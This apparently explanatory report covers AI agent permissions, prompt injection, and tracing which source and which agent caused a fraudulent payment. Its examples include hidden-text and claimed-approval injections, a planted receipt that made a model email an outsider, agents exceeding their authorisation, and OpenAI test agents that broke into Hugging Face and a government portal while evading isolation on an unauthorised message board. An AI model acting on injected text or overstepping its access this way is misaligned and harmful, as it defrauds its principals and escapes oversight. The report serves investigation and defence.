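Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users in June had written a permanent rule approving some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice allows nearly everything. About 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

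Users approved 97% of the prompts they did see. This figure is as ambiguous as the 93% that Parkinson and colleagues cite, but Anthropic also commissioned an experiment on how well people check the prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

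Anthropic published these results to argue for replacing the prompts with its own automatic check. The testers also weren't risking their own files, and people may be more careful with their own work. That is less likely to explain the decline within sessions, since the testers had no more at stake at the first prompt than at the fiftieth. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code put to them but only 3% of individual requests, so people may be better at deciding what an agent should be allowed to do when they judge a whole plan than when they judge two hundred separate requests.

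The manufacturer's clerk had been answering that question bit by bit for six months. Her manager was right that her approvals had become a formality, but removing them meant that a payment could go to a changed bank account without anyone approving it.

### How much access goes unused

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), written jointly with Cyera, covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Over 90 days, the workers used 4% of the permissions they held. The figure is low largely because many workers never opened applications they had access to. In most applications, only 4 workers in 100 did anything. Among those who did, 83% of permissions went unused, which is the better comparison for an agent that works every day. Both companies sell tools for controlling access or protecting data, and the sample comes from firms that had already bought such tools. The data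 also cover people, who mostly leave spare permissions alone. Goel's agent ran commands its task didn't call for, which suggests that we can't assume the same of a language model.

NHI Mgmt Group, which trains people to manage machine accounts, relays figures from the security company Sonrai showing that 92% of cloud identities with access to sensitive permissions didn't use them in 90 days, and that 87% of those idle identities were machines. The 92% is best treated as rough, because NHI Mgmt Group's own summary applies it to permissions instead of identities. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026*, also from a vendor, covers AI more directly. It found that 18% of organisations had roles with seriously excessive permissions that Amazon's AI services could take on immediately.

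Whether spare access leads to harm is much less certain. InfoQ (2026) describes interviews with 205 security leaders, conducted in December 2025 for Teleport, which sells access infrastructure. Overall, 59% had experienced or strongly suspected a security incident involving AI. Among organisations that had given AI broad permissions, the share was 76%. But companies that grant broad permissions probably also use AI for more things, so more can go wrong. The respondents were also judging their own incidents.

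### Agents without an owner

The technician who had given the agent the shared password left the manufacturer in month 7. The company closed her personal login that afternoon. The agent kept using the shared account, and nobody still at the company knew why.

Published counts of this problem cover accounts, and there are no reliable figures for agents. Veza, another seller of access-management software, found 824,000 accounts with working permissions and no human owner in the personnel records, 8% of those it examined. The count may include accounts designed to have no single owner. It would miss an agent whose listed owner has moved to another department and forgotten about it.

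### Why the history is hard to audit and hard to undo

An auditor who reviewed the manufacturer's changes one at a time would find little to object to. The migration was a real project, the manager was entitled to change the approval setting, and the software update was routine. The danger came from combining the right to edit supplier records with the right to release payments, and nobody had ever considered the two together. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the same pattern within a single task as "semantic privilege escalation", a series of authorised tool calls whose combined effect goes beyond what anyone meant to authorise. Checking each call separately can't detect it, just as checking each change ticket separately wouldn't have detected the manufacturer's problem.

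A yearly audit can also miss the problem because of its timing. If the manufacturer's audit had fallen in month 5, the auditor would have seen an agent that could edit supplier records and a clerk who released every payment, and could fairly have accepted that arrangement. An audit in month 12 would show whatever settings the staff had put in place after the fraud. Only a dated history shows that the two rights overlapped from month 6 onwards.

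When companies remove permissions, they have the opposite problem, because nobody knows what will stop working. Cyera tells companies that they can revoke unused access without anyone noticing. NHI Mgmt Group says that security teams find idle permissions quickly but struggle to remove them safely, because manual clean-up can break running systems. Cyera is probably right about employees who never open an application, but the manufacturer's shared account is a harder case. If the company removed the account's right to edit supplier records, the address script would fail, perhaps without an error message, and invoices would go to old addresses until somebody complained.

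### Reviews and removal

The traditional remedy is a periodic access review, in which a manager confirms or removes each permission on a list. Reviews need no new technology, and a good reviewer can notice a dangerous combination, but the lists can be very long. Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory* reports that Veza counted more than 230 billion permissions, or about 22,000 per account if both of Veza's counts cover the same accounts. Reviewing such a list resembles answering permission prompts, and the testers' results give little reason to expect much care by line 300. The manufacturer's list is short, but a reviewer who asked whether the shared account still needed to edit supplier records would have been told, correctly, that it did.

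Removing every permission that has gone unused for 90 days takes less judgement, because software can track use. This rule would have removed the agent's idle right to change bank details in time, but only if the agent had had its own account. The agent shared an account with the script, whose weekly edits kept the permission in use. The rule also would not remove dangerous permissions that the agent uses daily, such as the right to release payments, and it would delete permissions that a company needs once a year to close its books. For doubtful cases, NHI Mgmt Group suggests a quarantine, in which the company removes an account's access but keeps the account, so that someone can restore a permission on request.

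### Expiry by default

A permission can also lapse by itself unless someone renews it. Yu and colleagues show what this adds with an agent that reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message. Each step needs one permission, and they count every permission that is available at a step that doesn't need it:

- If the agent gets all three permissions at the start, the count is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.
- If it gets each permission when first needed and keeps it, the count is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.
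- If each permission ends with its step, the count is 0.

Waiting to grant a permission until it is needed halves the count but doesn't reduce privilege creep, since in both of the first two cases the agent reaches the last step with two permissions it no longer needs. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 longer workflows they constructed. The average counts were 26, 13 and 0, and permissions left over after use accounted for 13 under both methods that never revoked permissions.

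They also ran a small model, Qwen2 7B, through a simulated email task. After the agent had sent its one legitimate message, a planted delivery receipt contained an instruction to send another to an outsider. The second message went out in all nine runs where the agent still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had ended.

This result is the best case for expiry, because Yu and colleagues told the system in advance which permission each step required, and no workflow needed the same permission twice. In real work an agent often needs a permission again, and if it has already expired, the job stalls or somebody has to click through another prompt. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can do much of the work of setting permissions. Companies settled for permissions by role, according to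 the paper, because nobody could set up a person's access afresh for every task, whereas an agent's task arrives as text from which a program can work out the permissions. At the manufacturer, that text would have to come from the company, because a program that worked out permissions from incoming email would have given the fraudster what he asked for.

### Earning authority under a fixed ceiling

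Many companies widen an agent's permissions as it proves itself, which is more or less what the manufacturer did in month 6. Zhang and Zhang accept the practice but want a limit that no track record can move. In their model a grant fixes a ceiling, *B*, which is the set of effects the agent may ever have under that grant. At any time *t* the agent's active authority is

*P*(*t*) = *P*′(*t*) ∩ *B*

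where *P*′(*t*) is the authority that the system proposes to give it. Whatever lies outside *B* drops out. The system may narrow the active authority freely, but may widen it only when evidence named in the grant is present. Raising the ceiling takes a new grant from a person.

They insist on the ceiling because an agent's test results and success rates often come from the same sessions that would benefit from more authority. Good performance is also weak evidence of resistance to manipulation. The manufacturer's agent had handled invoices correctly for six months, which showed that it was good at processing genuine invoices but not how it would respond to a forged request.

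The grant also lists the changes that leave it in force, such as a new version of the model or an additional tool. Any other change suspends it, even if the agent's permitted effects stay the same. If the manufacturer's grant had not allowed for a new credential, the technician's shortcut in month 4 would have stopped the agent until someone looked at it. But if every change suspended the grant, many harmless changes would stop the agent too.

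Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can make its effects exceed the ceilings that people have set. The proof assumes that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected action, never underestimates what an action will do, and holds any helper agents to the ceilings too. Their model is formal, and they report no measurements. They acknowledge that choosing a ceiling is difficult, because a high one protects little and a low one interrupts useful work.

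The ceiling is fairly easy to choose for an accounts-payable agent, and it would exclude changes to bank details. The migration would then have needed a separate grant with its own ceiling. The model guarantees only that every effect falls under at least one ceiling that someone has set, so a company that issues a new grant whenever the old one is too restrictive can accumulate ceilings just as it accumulated permissions. The migration grant would therefore still have needed an end date.

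## Finding out whose instructions the agent acted on

The permission history shows how the agent was able to change a supplier's bank details. But to find out why it did so that morning, after not using the permission for at least 90 days, the investigator has to look at the text the agent was working from.

### One text from many writers

The model receives its context as a single text that includes both the company's instructions and the fraudster's email. The software around the model labels each part with a role, such as "system" for the company's instructions or "tool" for outside material, and developers train models to give the roles different weight.

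These labels are weak. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internal states of several models and found that they identify who is speaking more by the style of a text, or by statements in it about its source, than by its label. Anyone who can get text to the model may therefore gain the kind of unlisted authority that the fraudster had. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) argues that software which accepts any well-formed amount or destination from the model lets the model make a decision that nobody should trust it to make.

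According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), language models inherently don't distinguish instructions from data, which makes them a permanent version of Hardy's confused deputy. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form, and programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's warning that prompt injection may never have a similarly complete fix.

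### Evidence and instructions

An agent has to use material from strangers, such as the invoices it pays. In *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish material that carries delegated authority from environmental content. Material carries delegated authority if it comes from the principal or if the principal has explicitly endorsed it. Environmental content, which includes web pages, tool results, stored notes and other agents' output, may influence a decision but has no authority of its own.

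Grammatical form doesn't reliably distinguish instructions from evidence. "Please update our record" is a command, while "we have changed banks, and this is our new account number" is a statement of fact, and either could have produced the fraudulent change. A filter that looked for commands in incoming email would have let the second one through.

A better test is whether the source has the authority to determine the particular value. For example, a supplier's invoice can determine how much the supplier is asking for, but an unchecked email can't determine where the money goes, however it is worded. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test separately to the choice of tool and to each value in a call, because a source may have authority over one but not another.

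The "gap" in the title of Wu and Liu's paper is the difference between what a principal meant to authorise and what the agent did. Wu and Liu attribute it to incomplete instructions, to outside content that the agent treats as authoritative, and to limits that get lost when work passes between agents. Any of these could lead to the same unauthorised payment, and clearer instructions from the principal would do little about an instruction planted in outside content. The paper is a position paper without experiments, and it assumes that the principal had an intention with which the action can be compared. The manufacturer had no policy on changes to bank details, so the investigator can show that the email steered the agent, but not that the agent went against anyone's decision.

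### Instructions hidden in a document

In a prompt injection, someone places text where a model will read it, to make it follow the writer's wishes instead of those of the person it works for. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a line in white type on a white background, asking for a list of the company's unpaid bills. The agent would receive that line even though a clerk wouldn't see it. The damage can extend beyond data. Ye and colleagues cite research in which attackers used an emailed invitation to locate someone and turn on a boiler.

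An investigator should therefore read the text that the software extracted from a document, because the page on her screen may not show all of it. In the manufacturer's case she would find nothing concealed, since anyone who opened the shared mailbox could have read the fraudster's request.

### Claimed authority

The fraudster could also have written "your finance director has approved this". If the director really had approved it, there should be a record in a system that outsiders can't write to. In the agent's context, a true report of an approval looks the same as an invented one. Ye and colleagues found that models give weight to a text's claims about itself, which suggests that such a sentence can deceive the agent even when it is labelled as outside material.

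Labels that developers add as ordinary text have the same weakness. A company may mark its own records "trusted source", but a stranger can type the same words into an email. The investigator should look for the approval wherever the director normally records approvals, and treat the sentence in the email only as evidence that someone made the claim.

### Memory that passes between users

One user's instruction can also affect another user's task without any attacker. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that serve several people and keep a shared memory. In one test in a simulated Slack workspace, a user asked the agent to post meeting notes in #general. The agent replied that #general was for official announcements and suggested #random, and the user agreed. Later, another user asked it to post a survey in the channel with the most members. That was #general,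 but the agent posted the survey in #random, where it reached half as many people.

Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions of this kind, each reasonable for the user who introduced it. They changed the outcome of 57% to 71% of later runs, depending on the data. The rates are high partly because the conventions were meant to cause errors, the later tasks were closely related to them, and the agent could do every task correctly without the shared memory. All the tests used one older model, GPT-4o. The tests show how easily an agent can apply one user's preference to another user's work, but they don't measure how often this happens in offices.

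Cleaning each conversation before storing it reduced the rate from 57% to 6% in the Slack tests. It worked less well for an agent that queried two hospital databases, where the rate fell from 71% to 33% for one and from 60% to 41% for the other. That agent also stored the code it had written, and a convention could remain in the code after cleaning had removed the sentence that introduced it. For one of the databases, nearly all the failures were confident wrong answers, which a user would have no reason to question.

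An agent with memory can also disclose one user's information to another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which an agent searched all users' stored entries together and returned some that belonged to someone else. Keeping separate stores or checking who owned each entry prevented this. Neither helps much when a team shares its memory on purpose. For that case, Yang and colleagues suggest tagging each entry with the user and task it came from and the scope in which it applies.

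### Requests that carry the sender's privileges

When one agent asks another for help, the second agent may gain the first one's access. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of an analyst's assistant that can read customer transactions because it prepares quarterly reports. It asks a second agent to summarise recent transactions for certain accounts, and the second agent then works with customer records that nobody gave it access to. The article calls this a "ghost permission". Its author is developing a protocol to prevent such cases and so has a stake in the problem, but the same mechanism let Bob read Alice's password file.

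Wu, Liu and colleagues hold that the first agent's authorisation doesn't automatically pass to the second, and that the request is just more environmental content to the second agent. They also show how a user's limits can be lost as a task passes between agents. A traveller asks for an economy flight tomorrow morning for under $250. One agent picks a morning departure, a second picks an economy ticket at $235, and a booking service adds $28 in taxes and seat fees without checking the budget. The traveller pays $263, although each step looked acceptable on its own. An investigator who read only the booking service's context might not find the budget there.

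### When nobody asked for it

If an investigator finds no text in the context that explains an action, the agent may have taken it as a convenient step towards a legitimate goal. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2% of the tasks they received. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), Cao, Zeng and colleagues built 648 tasks that involved no attacker. Each could be finished properly but also offered a tempting unauthorised shortcut. In 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the shortcut was usually unnecessary.

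### What happens when only the source changes

Liao and colleagues tested whether models take account of where a statement comes from. They prepared 450 tasks in which the agent had to choose its next action, each with enough trusted evidence to determine the right choice. They then added a statement in two versions that differed only in a line marking its source as either trusted and current or untrusted and external.

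Some of the added statements supported the right action and others competed with it. For example, in a task where the agent should exchange an item, the supporting statement was that the customer had requested an exchange, and the competing one was that the agent should cancel the order. Across five open-weight models, switching the label changed which tool or value the model chose in 5.4% of competing cases and 1.7% of supporting ones.

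The 5.4% measures how often the label changed the answer, not how often the answer was wrong. A model that obeyed every statement or ignored every statement would score zero, because the label would not affect its answers. Most of the changes were improvements. When the label on a competing statement switched from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of answers went from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong.

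The error rates are more useful to an investigator. The models were wrong in 6.7% of cases without any added statement, in 12.2% with a competing statement marked trusted, and in 9.5% with the same statement marked untrusted. Honestly marking the statement as untrusted removed about half of the additional errors. These runs also included a written policy on which sources may decide what. Without it, the error rate for untrusted competing statements was 14.9%. The policy reduced errors from 20.8% to 2.7% for one model but made no difference for another. Writing such a policy into an agent's instructions takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but it doesn't stop outsiders from influencing the agent.

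A second test shows how one source can hide the influence of another. In a baggage task, the current user had authorised two bags, but an old stored preference was for four. With both in the context, the model Qwen3-4B chose two. When Liao and colleagues removed the current authorisation, it chose four, and when they removed the old preference as well, it went back to two. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of comparisons. An agent can therefore act correctly for months, then follow an unauthorised source as soon as the authorised one is missing.

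The tasks deliberately mixed good and bad sources, so these figures don't show how often agents go wrong in real use. The models were also fairly small. And because the source label was only a line of text, the study can't show whether models keep track of the channel a statement actually came through.

### Tracing an action through the log

Searching a long log by hand is slow, and which part is relevant depends on the question. The rule that led an agent to cancel a reservation is in one part of the log, while the reservation number it used may come from another. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a method that starts with a specific question about an action and looks for the step in the log that answers it.

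Their method pairs the real action with an alternative that leaves out whatever the question is about. If the question is where a reservation number came from, the alternative is to proceed without committing to that number. A small open-weight model reads the log and compares the two. For each token *i* in the log (a word or part of a word), the method calculates *a*, which is how sensitive the model's preference for the real action is to that token, and *R*, which is how closely the token matches the question. It combines them into a weight:

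*w*(*i*) = *a*(*i*) × exp(*R*(*i*) ÷ *τ*)

A lower *τ* makes the match with the question count for more. A step's score is the sum of its tokens' weights divided by the square root of the number of tokens, which keeps long steps from scoring highest on length alone. Three small models each rank the steps. If all three rank the same step first, that step is the answer. Otherwise, another small model chooses among their top candidates.

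Liu and colleagues wrote 1,396 audit questions about simulated tasks. They used 1,041 of them for the main test, all about actions by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The table compares how often the right source was found by their method and by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the models they asked to read the whole log.

| Question | Liu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
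| Where did a value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to an unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

Despite its overall advantage, the method is weak at identifying where a value came from, which is the question the manufacturer most needs to answer. In 73.3% of its errors on that question, the method chose a later mention of the value. In one case, an agent found a postcode in a customer's order history at step 12 and reused it at step 17, and the method picked step 17. The reference answers are also open to some dispute, because reviewers flagged 17.6% of them as having another plausible source.

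### Asking the agent why it did it

If the investigator asked the agent why it changed the bank details, the model would generate an answer from whatever text the software then supplied. If that text included the original email, the fraudster's claims could shape the explanation just as they had shaped the action. Without the email, the explanation would be a guess.

Liu and colleagues' results indirectly test whether a model can explain its own actions better than other models can. Given logs of its own actions, GPT-4.1 named the right source 57.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 60.4% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.6%, so having produced the actions gave GPT-4.1 no obvious advantage. The experiment wasn't designed to test self-explanation, and GPT-4.1 read the logs as an outsider would. Still, the results give an investigator no reason to trust a model's account of its own actions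 over another reader's.

Such an explanation can be a useful lead. If the agent says the director had approved the change, the investigator can look for that claim in the context and then check whether the director did approve it. Notes that the model wrote before acting are somewhat better evidence, because they may have influenced what it did next, but they can leave out what mattered. Liu and colleagues say that their own method finds evidence in the visible history but doesn't establish what caused the action inside the model or who is responsible.

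### The account number in the email

The investigator first needs all the text the model received before each call, including instructions, attachments and stored notes as they stood at the time. If the software didn't keep this text, she can rebuild much of it from the mailbox and backups, though she may miss something. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* warns that state can carry over between an agent's sessions without showing up in ordinary debugging.

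Suppose she finds a note in the agent's memory that reads "bank details in supplier documents replace those on file". The technician gave the agent this rule in month 4, for the migration of the old supplier files, and the software has kept it since. She now labels each part of the context with its source and what that source had the authority to decide.

| Part of the context | Source | What it may settle |
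|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The company | Which invoices to pay, and when |
| Note from the migration | The technician, in month 4 | Nothing, since the migration is over |
| Invoice for 48,200 euros | The genuine supplier | The amount claimed |
| Matching order | The accounting system | Whether the company owes the money |
| Email about the new account | An unknown outsider | Only that someone has asked for a change |

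A second person should fill in the last column independently. When Liao and colleagues asked three outside annotators to label evidence this way, the majority view matched the original labels only 79% of the time.

Next she traces each value in the call that changed the supplier's record. The agent had looked up the supplier number in the accounting system. For the new account number, she searches the context, allowing for different spacing, and finds that it first appears in the fraudster's email.

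The payment is more misleading. The payment call contained only the supplier number and the amount. The accounting system took the account number from the supplier's record, where the agent had copied it from the email shortly before. An investigator who traced the number only as far as that record would conclude that it came from the company's own trusted data. Wu, Liu and colleagues call it "authority promotion" when outside content enters a stored record and later steps treat it as authoritative. The investigator has to trace the number back until she reaches a person or something from outside the company. Software can also check a value's origin before a call goes through, as *AgentCap* (2026) does.

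Finally, she reruns the task with parts of the context removed. She uses a test copy of the accounting system and the same version of the model, if it is still available, and repeats each run because the results vary. Removing the whole email would tell her little, since the agent would have no new account number to enter. She instead deletes the sentence that asks for the change and leaves the number in the signature. Suppose she gets these results:

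| Context | Runs in which the agent changed the bank details |
|---|---|
| Everything | 19 of 20 |
| Without the migration note | 6 of 20 |
| Without the request in the email | 10 of 20 |
| Without either | 0 of 20 |

Removing the note prevented 13 of the 19 changes and removing the request prevented 9, so both texts mattered. Because those numbers add up to more than 19, she can't assign each text a separate share of the blame. She also had to remove both together, because if either one had been enough to produce the change every time, removing them one at a time would have made both look harmless.

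The reruns show how the agent tends to behave with each text, but they can't prove why it acted as it did on the morning of the fraud. Most likely, it acted on the fraudster's request and was much readier to comply because of the technician's old rule. Blocking the fraudster's address would leave that rule in the agent's memory, where it could make the agent just as ready to comply with the next email that gives a new account number.

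## Identifying which agent acted, and for whom

So far the investigator has assumed that the agent changed the bank details. The accounting system's log doesn't prove it, because it records only the user account, which the agent shares with two scripts. Suppose the agent's software kept its tool calls, and one of them contains the fraudster's bank account number and matches the time of the change to the second. The address script runs on Sundays, but the fraud happened on a Tuesday, and the other script only exports reports. The investigator can then conclude that the agent made the change, but only because the software happened to keep the calls.

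Attribution means linking an action to the agent that performed it and to the principals it acted for. She has linked the change to the agent. Linking it to a principal is harder, because nobody at the company told the agent to make it.

### Where the trail breaks

If an agent works with an employee's login, its actions appear in the log under that employee's name, even if the employee did nothing. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, reports that systems often log the calls an agent makes on a user's behalf in exactly the same way as the user's own actions.

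Several programs can also share the account recorded in a log, as in the manufacturer's log. Infosecurity Magazine lists shared accounts and borrowed logins as obstacles to attribution, and the Cloud Security Alliance's survey found that both are common.

The investigator can also lose the trail when one agent hands work to another. If the payment agent had asked a second agent to release the money, the accounting system might have logged only the second one. She would then have to match the two agents' records, which may not contain what she needs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

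### Impersonation and delegation

OAuth is a family of standards that lets a program use another system on someone's behalf without that person's password. The program presents a token, which is usually a digitally signed set of statements about who is asking and what they may do. *RFC 8693*, the standard for OAuth Token Exchange, distinguishes two ways for a program to act for someone. With impersonation, the receiving system can't tell the program from the person. With delegation, the program keeps its own identity and acts openly as the person's representative.

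The table shows how the fraudulent payment would appear in the log under the manufacturer's current arrangement and under each alternative, if the agent acted for the accounts manager.

| Arrangement | Log line |
|---|---|
| Shared account | `09:42:10 pay 48200.00 EUR user=ap-shared` |
| Impersonation | `09:42:10 pay 48200.00 EUR user=ap-manager` |
| Delegation | `09:42:10 pay 48200.00 EUR user=ap-manager actor=invoice-agent` |

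The first line is vague, but the second is worse, because it wrongly suggests that the manager released the payment in person. The manager would have to prove otherwise, perhaps by showing that they were on a train at 09:42.

A company can restrict an impersonating agent quite tightly. Jones and colleagues allow for limits on what the agent may do and for how long, including a token that works only once. These limits reduce the damage an agent can do, but they don't help anyone find out afterwards whether the agent or the person acted.

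### Reading the "act" claim

To get a delegation token, the agent's software sends two tokens to the company's login server. The subject token identifies the person the agent will act for, and the actor token identifies the agent. If the software leaves out the actor token, the server can only issue a token for impersonation. Even if the software sends both tokens, the server might not issue one that names both the person and the agent.

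A token for the payment could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "accounting-system",
  "sub": "ap-manager",
  "scope": "release-payments",
  "nbf": 1789458120,
  "exp": 1789458420,
  "act": {
    "iss": "company-login",
    "sub": "invoice-agent"
  }
}
```

Each field is a "claim", meaning a statement that the issuer makes about the token or the people and programs it concerns.

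| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The server that issued the token |
| `aud` | The system that should accept it |
| `sub` | The subject, on whose behalf the agent acts |
| `scope` | The rights the token carries |
| `nbf`, `exp` | The start and end of its validity, in seconds since the beginning of 1970; here it lasts five minutes |
| `act` | The actor, which is the party now using the token |
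| `iss` and `sub` inside `act` | The actor's name and the server that assigned it, since two servers might use the same name |

The claims inside `act` only identify the actor. An expiry time there would have no effect, because the outer `exp` governs the whole token.

If the invoice agent passed the job to a payment agent, the server could put one `act` inside another:

```
"act": {
  "sub": "payment-agent",
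  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The outermost name is the current actor and the most deeply nested one is the earliest. The accounting system must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request, so it couldn't use the invoice agent's involvement as a reason to refuse the payment. An investigator can still use the names to trace the work back. A related claim, `may_act`, identifies a party eligible to act for the subject, and the server can check it before issuing a delegation token.

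The standard leaves much unspecified, including the trust arrangements between the parties. McGuinness (2026) says in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an early draft of a further standard, that existing specifications don't represent actors consistently across token types. A chain of names could therefore reach one system intact and disappear at the next. Older systems may accept only a simple key, so South suggests a gateway that checks the detailed token and exchanges it for one. The system behind the gateway would then log only the key, so the company would also have to keep the gateway's log.

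Even a complete token would not have identified the fraudster. The `sub` claim identifies the person whose authority the agent uses, but the agent may be carrying out someone else's wishes. The manager's name would have appeared on the payment even though the fraudster had steered it, and only the text the agent read could reveal the fraudster's part.

The manufacturer's agent also works through the mailbox with nobody present. If the manager had delegated nothing, a token with the manager's name in `sub` would falsely imply a grant. It would be more accurate to give the agent its own account, put that account in `sub` and leave out `act`. The company would then have to record separately who owns the agent and what authority they granted it.

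### What an agent's name should refer to

"Invoice-agent" could refer to several things, and each helps with a different part of the investigation.

| The name refers to | What it helps to establish | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Which other agents may have the same weakness | Unrelated companies use the same model |
| The configuration | What instructions, tools and credentials the agent had | Many copies can run at once, and settings change |
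| The running instance | Which context and tool calls belong to the action | It may exist for only a few minutes |
| The owner | Whom to ask, and who can stop the agent | One person may own many agents, or leave |

The log should name the running instance. If the company keeps a register, it can use an entry such as "invoice-agent, run 3112" to look up the configuration version, the model and the owner on that date. Nobody could identify the run from the model's name alone. The register should also give the owner's job title, because the technician who connected the agent to the shared account has left.

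South expects that companies will first extend the accounts they already use for software, adding the agent's model, provider and version. That would suit the manufacturer, but it works less well between companies, because a company can usually verify a program's identity only on machines it controls. Giving every program an identifier doesn't help if anyone can get one. An early registration method for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools, let any program register without a link to a real developer or organisation.

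It must also remain clear which agent acted, and for whom, when agents delegate work to one another. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the software around the model record each delegation, including the time, the acting component, the responsible principal and any approval in force. The software has to write this record because a model may misreport what it did. An agent could still delegate work without leaving a record if it had a way to communicate outside that software.

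### Finding the step that caused a failure

When several agents work on a task, an investigator may know which agent took each step without knowing which step went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tested whether language models could identify the faulty step. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer research questions.

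They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. Let *τ* be the original run and *τ*′ the same run with agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted. *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Then

Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0, and otherwise Δ(*i*, *t*) = 0

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts as the cause. At the manufacturer, stopping either the change of bank details or the payment would have kept the money from the fraudster, so the change counts as the cause because it came first. The definition excludes the technician's leftover rule and the manager's ticked box, because neither was a step in the run. The "responsible" agent in this research is therefore the one whose mistake made the task fail, and identifying it doesn't settle who is accountable.

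Zhang and colleagues tried three methods. One gave a model the whole log at once, another showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and the third had it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. At best, the methods identified the agent that made the mistake 53.5% of the time and the step where it happened only 14.2% of the time. No method found the step more than 8.77% of the time for the one hand-designed system, which was also the most elaborate.

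People find this hard too. Three experts spent 84.3 hours in total on the annotations, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. They settled the final labels by discussion, so some of the "correct" answers are judgement calls.

Newer methods do considerably better. *StepFinder* (2026) treats the log as a sequence over time and scores each step for signs of error. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, also compare each step with what came before and after it, and with the other behaviour of the agent that took it. They tested a range of methods on another set of failures, called TracerTraj:

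| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 59.8% | 20.5% |
| One step at a time | 68.0% | 22.4% |
| Repeated halving | 51.5% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model | 54.3% | 32.7% |
| StepFinder | 75.2% | 52.7% |
| ASCon | 81.0% | 63.3% |

The original methods also score higher here than on Who&When, so the rise from 14.2% to 63.3% comes partly from the change of dataset. On the same data, ASCon finds the right step nearly three times as often as the best of the three original methods. But it learned from labelled failures, and a company investigating its first fraud has none of its own to train it on.

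The scores for identifying the agent also overstate how accurate these methods are. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent may act many times in a run, so a method can choose the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent. ASCon chooses the wrong step in more than a third of cases, so an investigator could use it to decide where to start reading, but not to assign blame.

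### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) notes that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene. The attribution came from connecting Hugging Face's evidence of what the agents did with OpenAI's evidence of unusual activity in its test.

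That can take much longer. Infosecurity Magazine also describes an OpenAI agent that bypassed access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, wasn't notified until 10 September, twelve weeks later.

Identifying the agents as OpenAI's did not show which agents had done what. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

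About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. To check how complete their roughly 1,300 transcripts were, they looked for the agent that had written each of 100 random messages from the board. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They could also trace some work passed from one agent to another. One agent had assigned work to hundreds of others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that came from it, sometimes through intermediaries.

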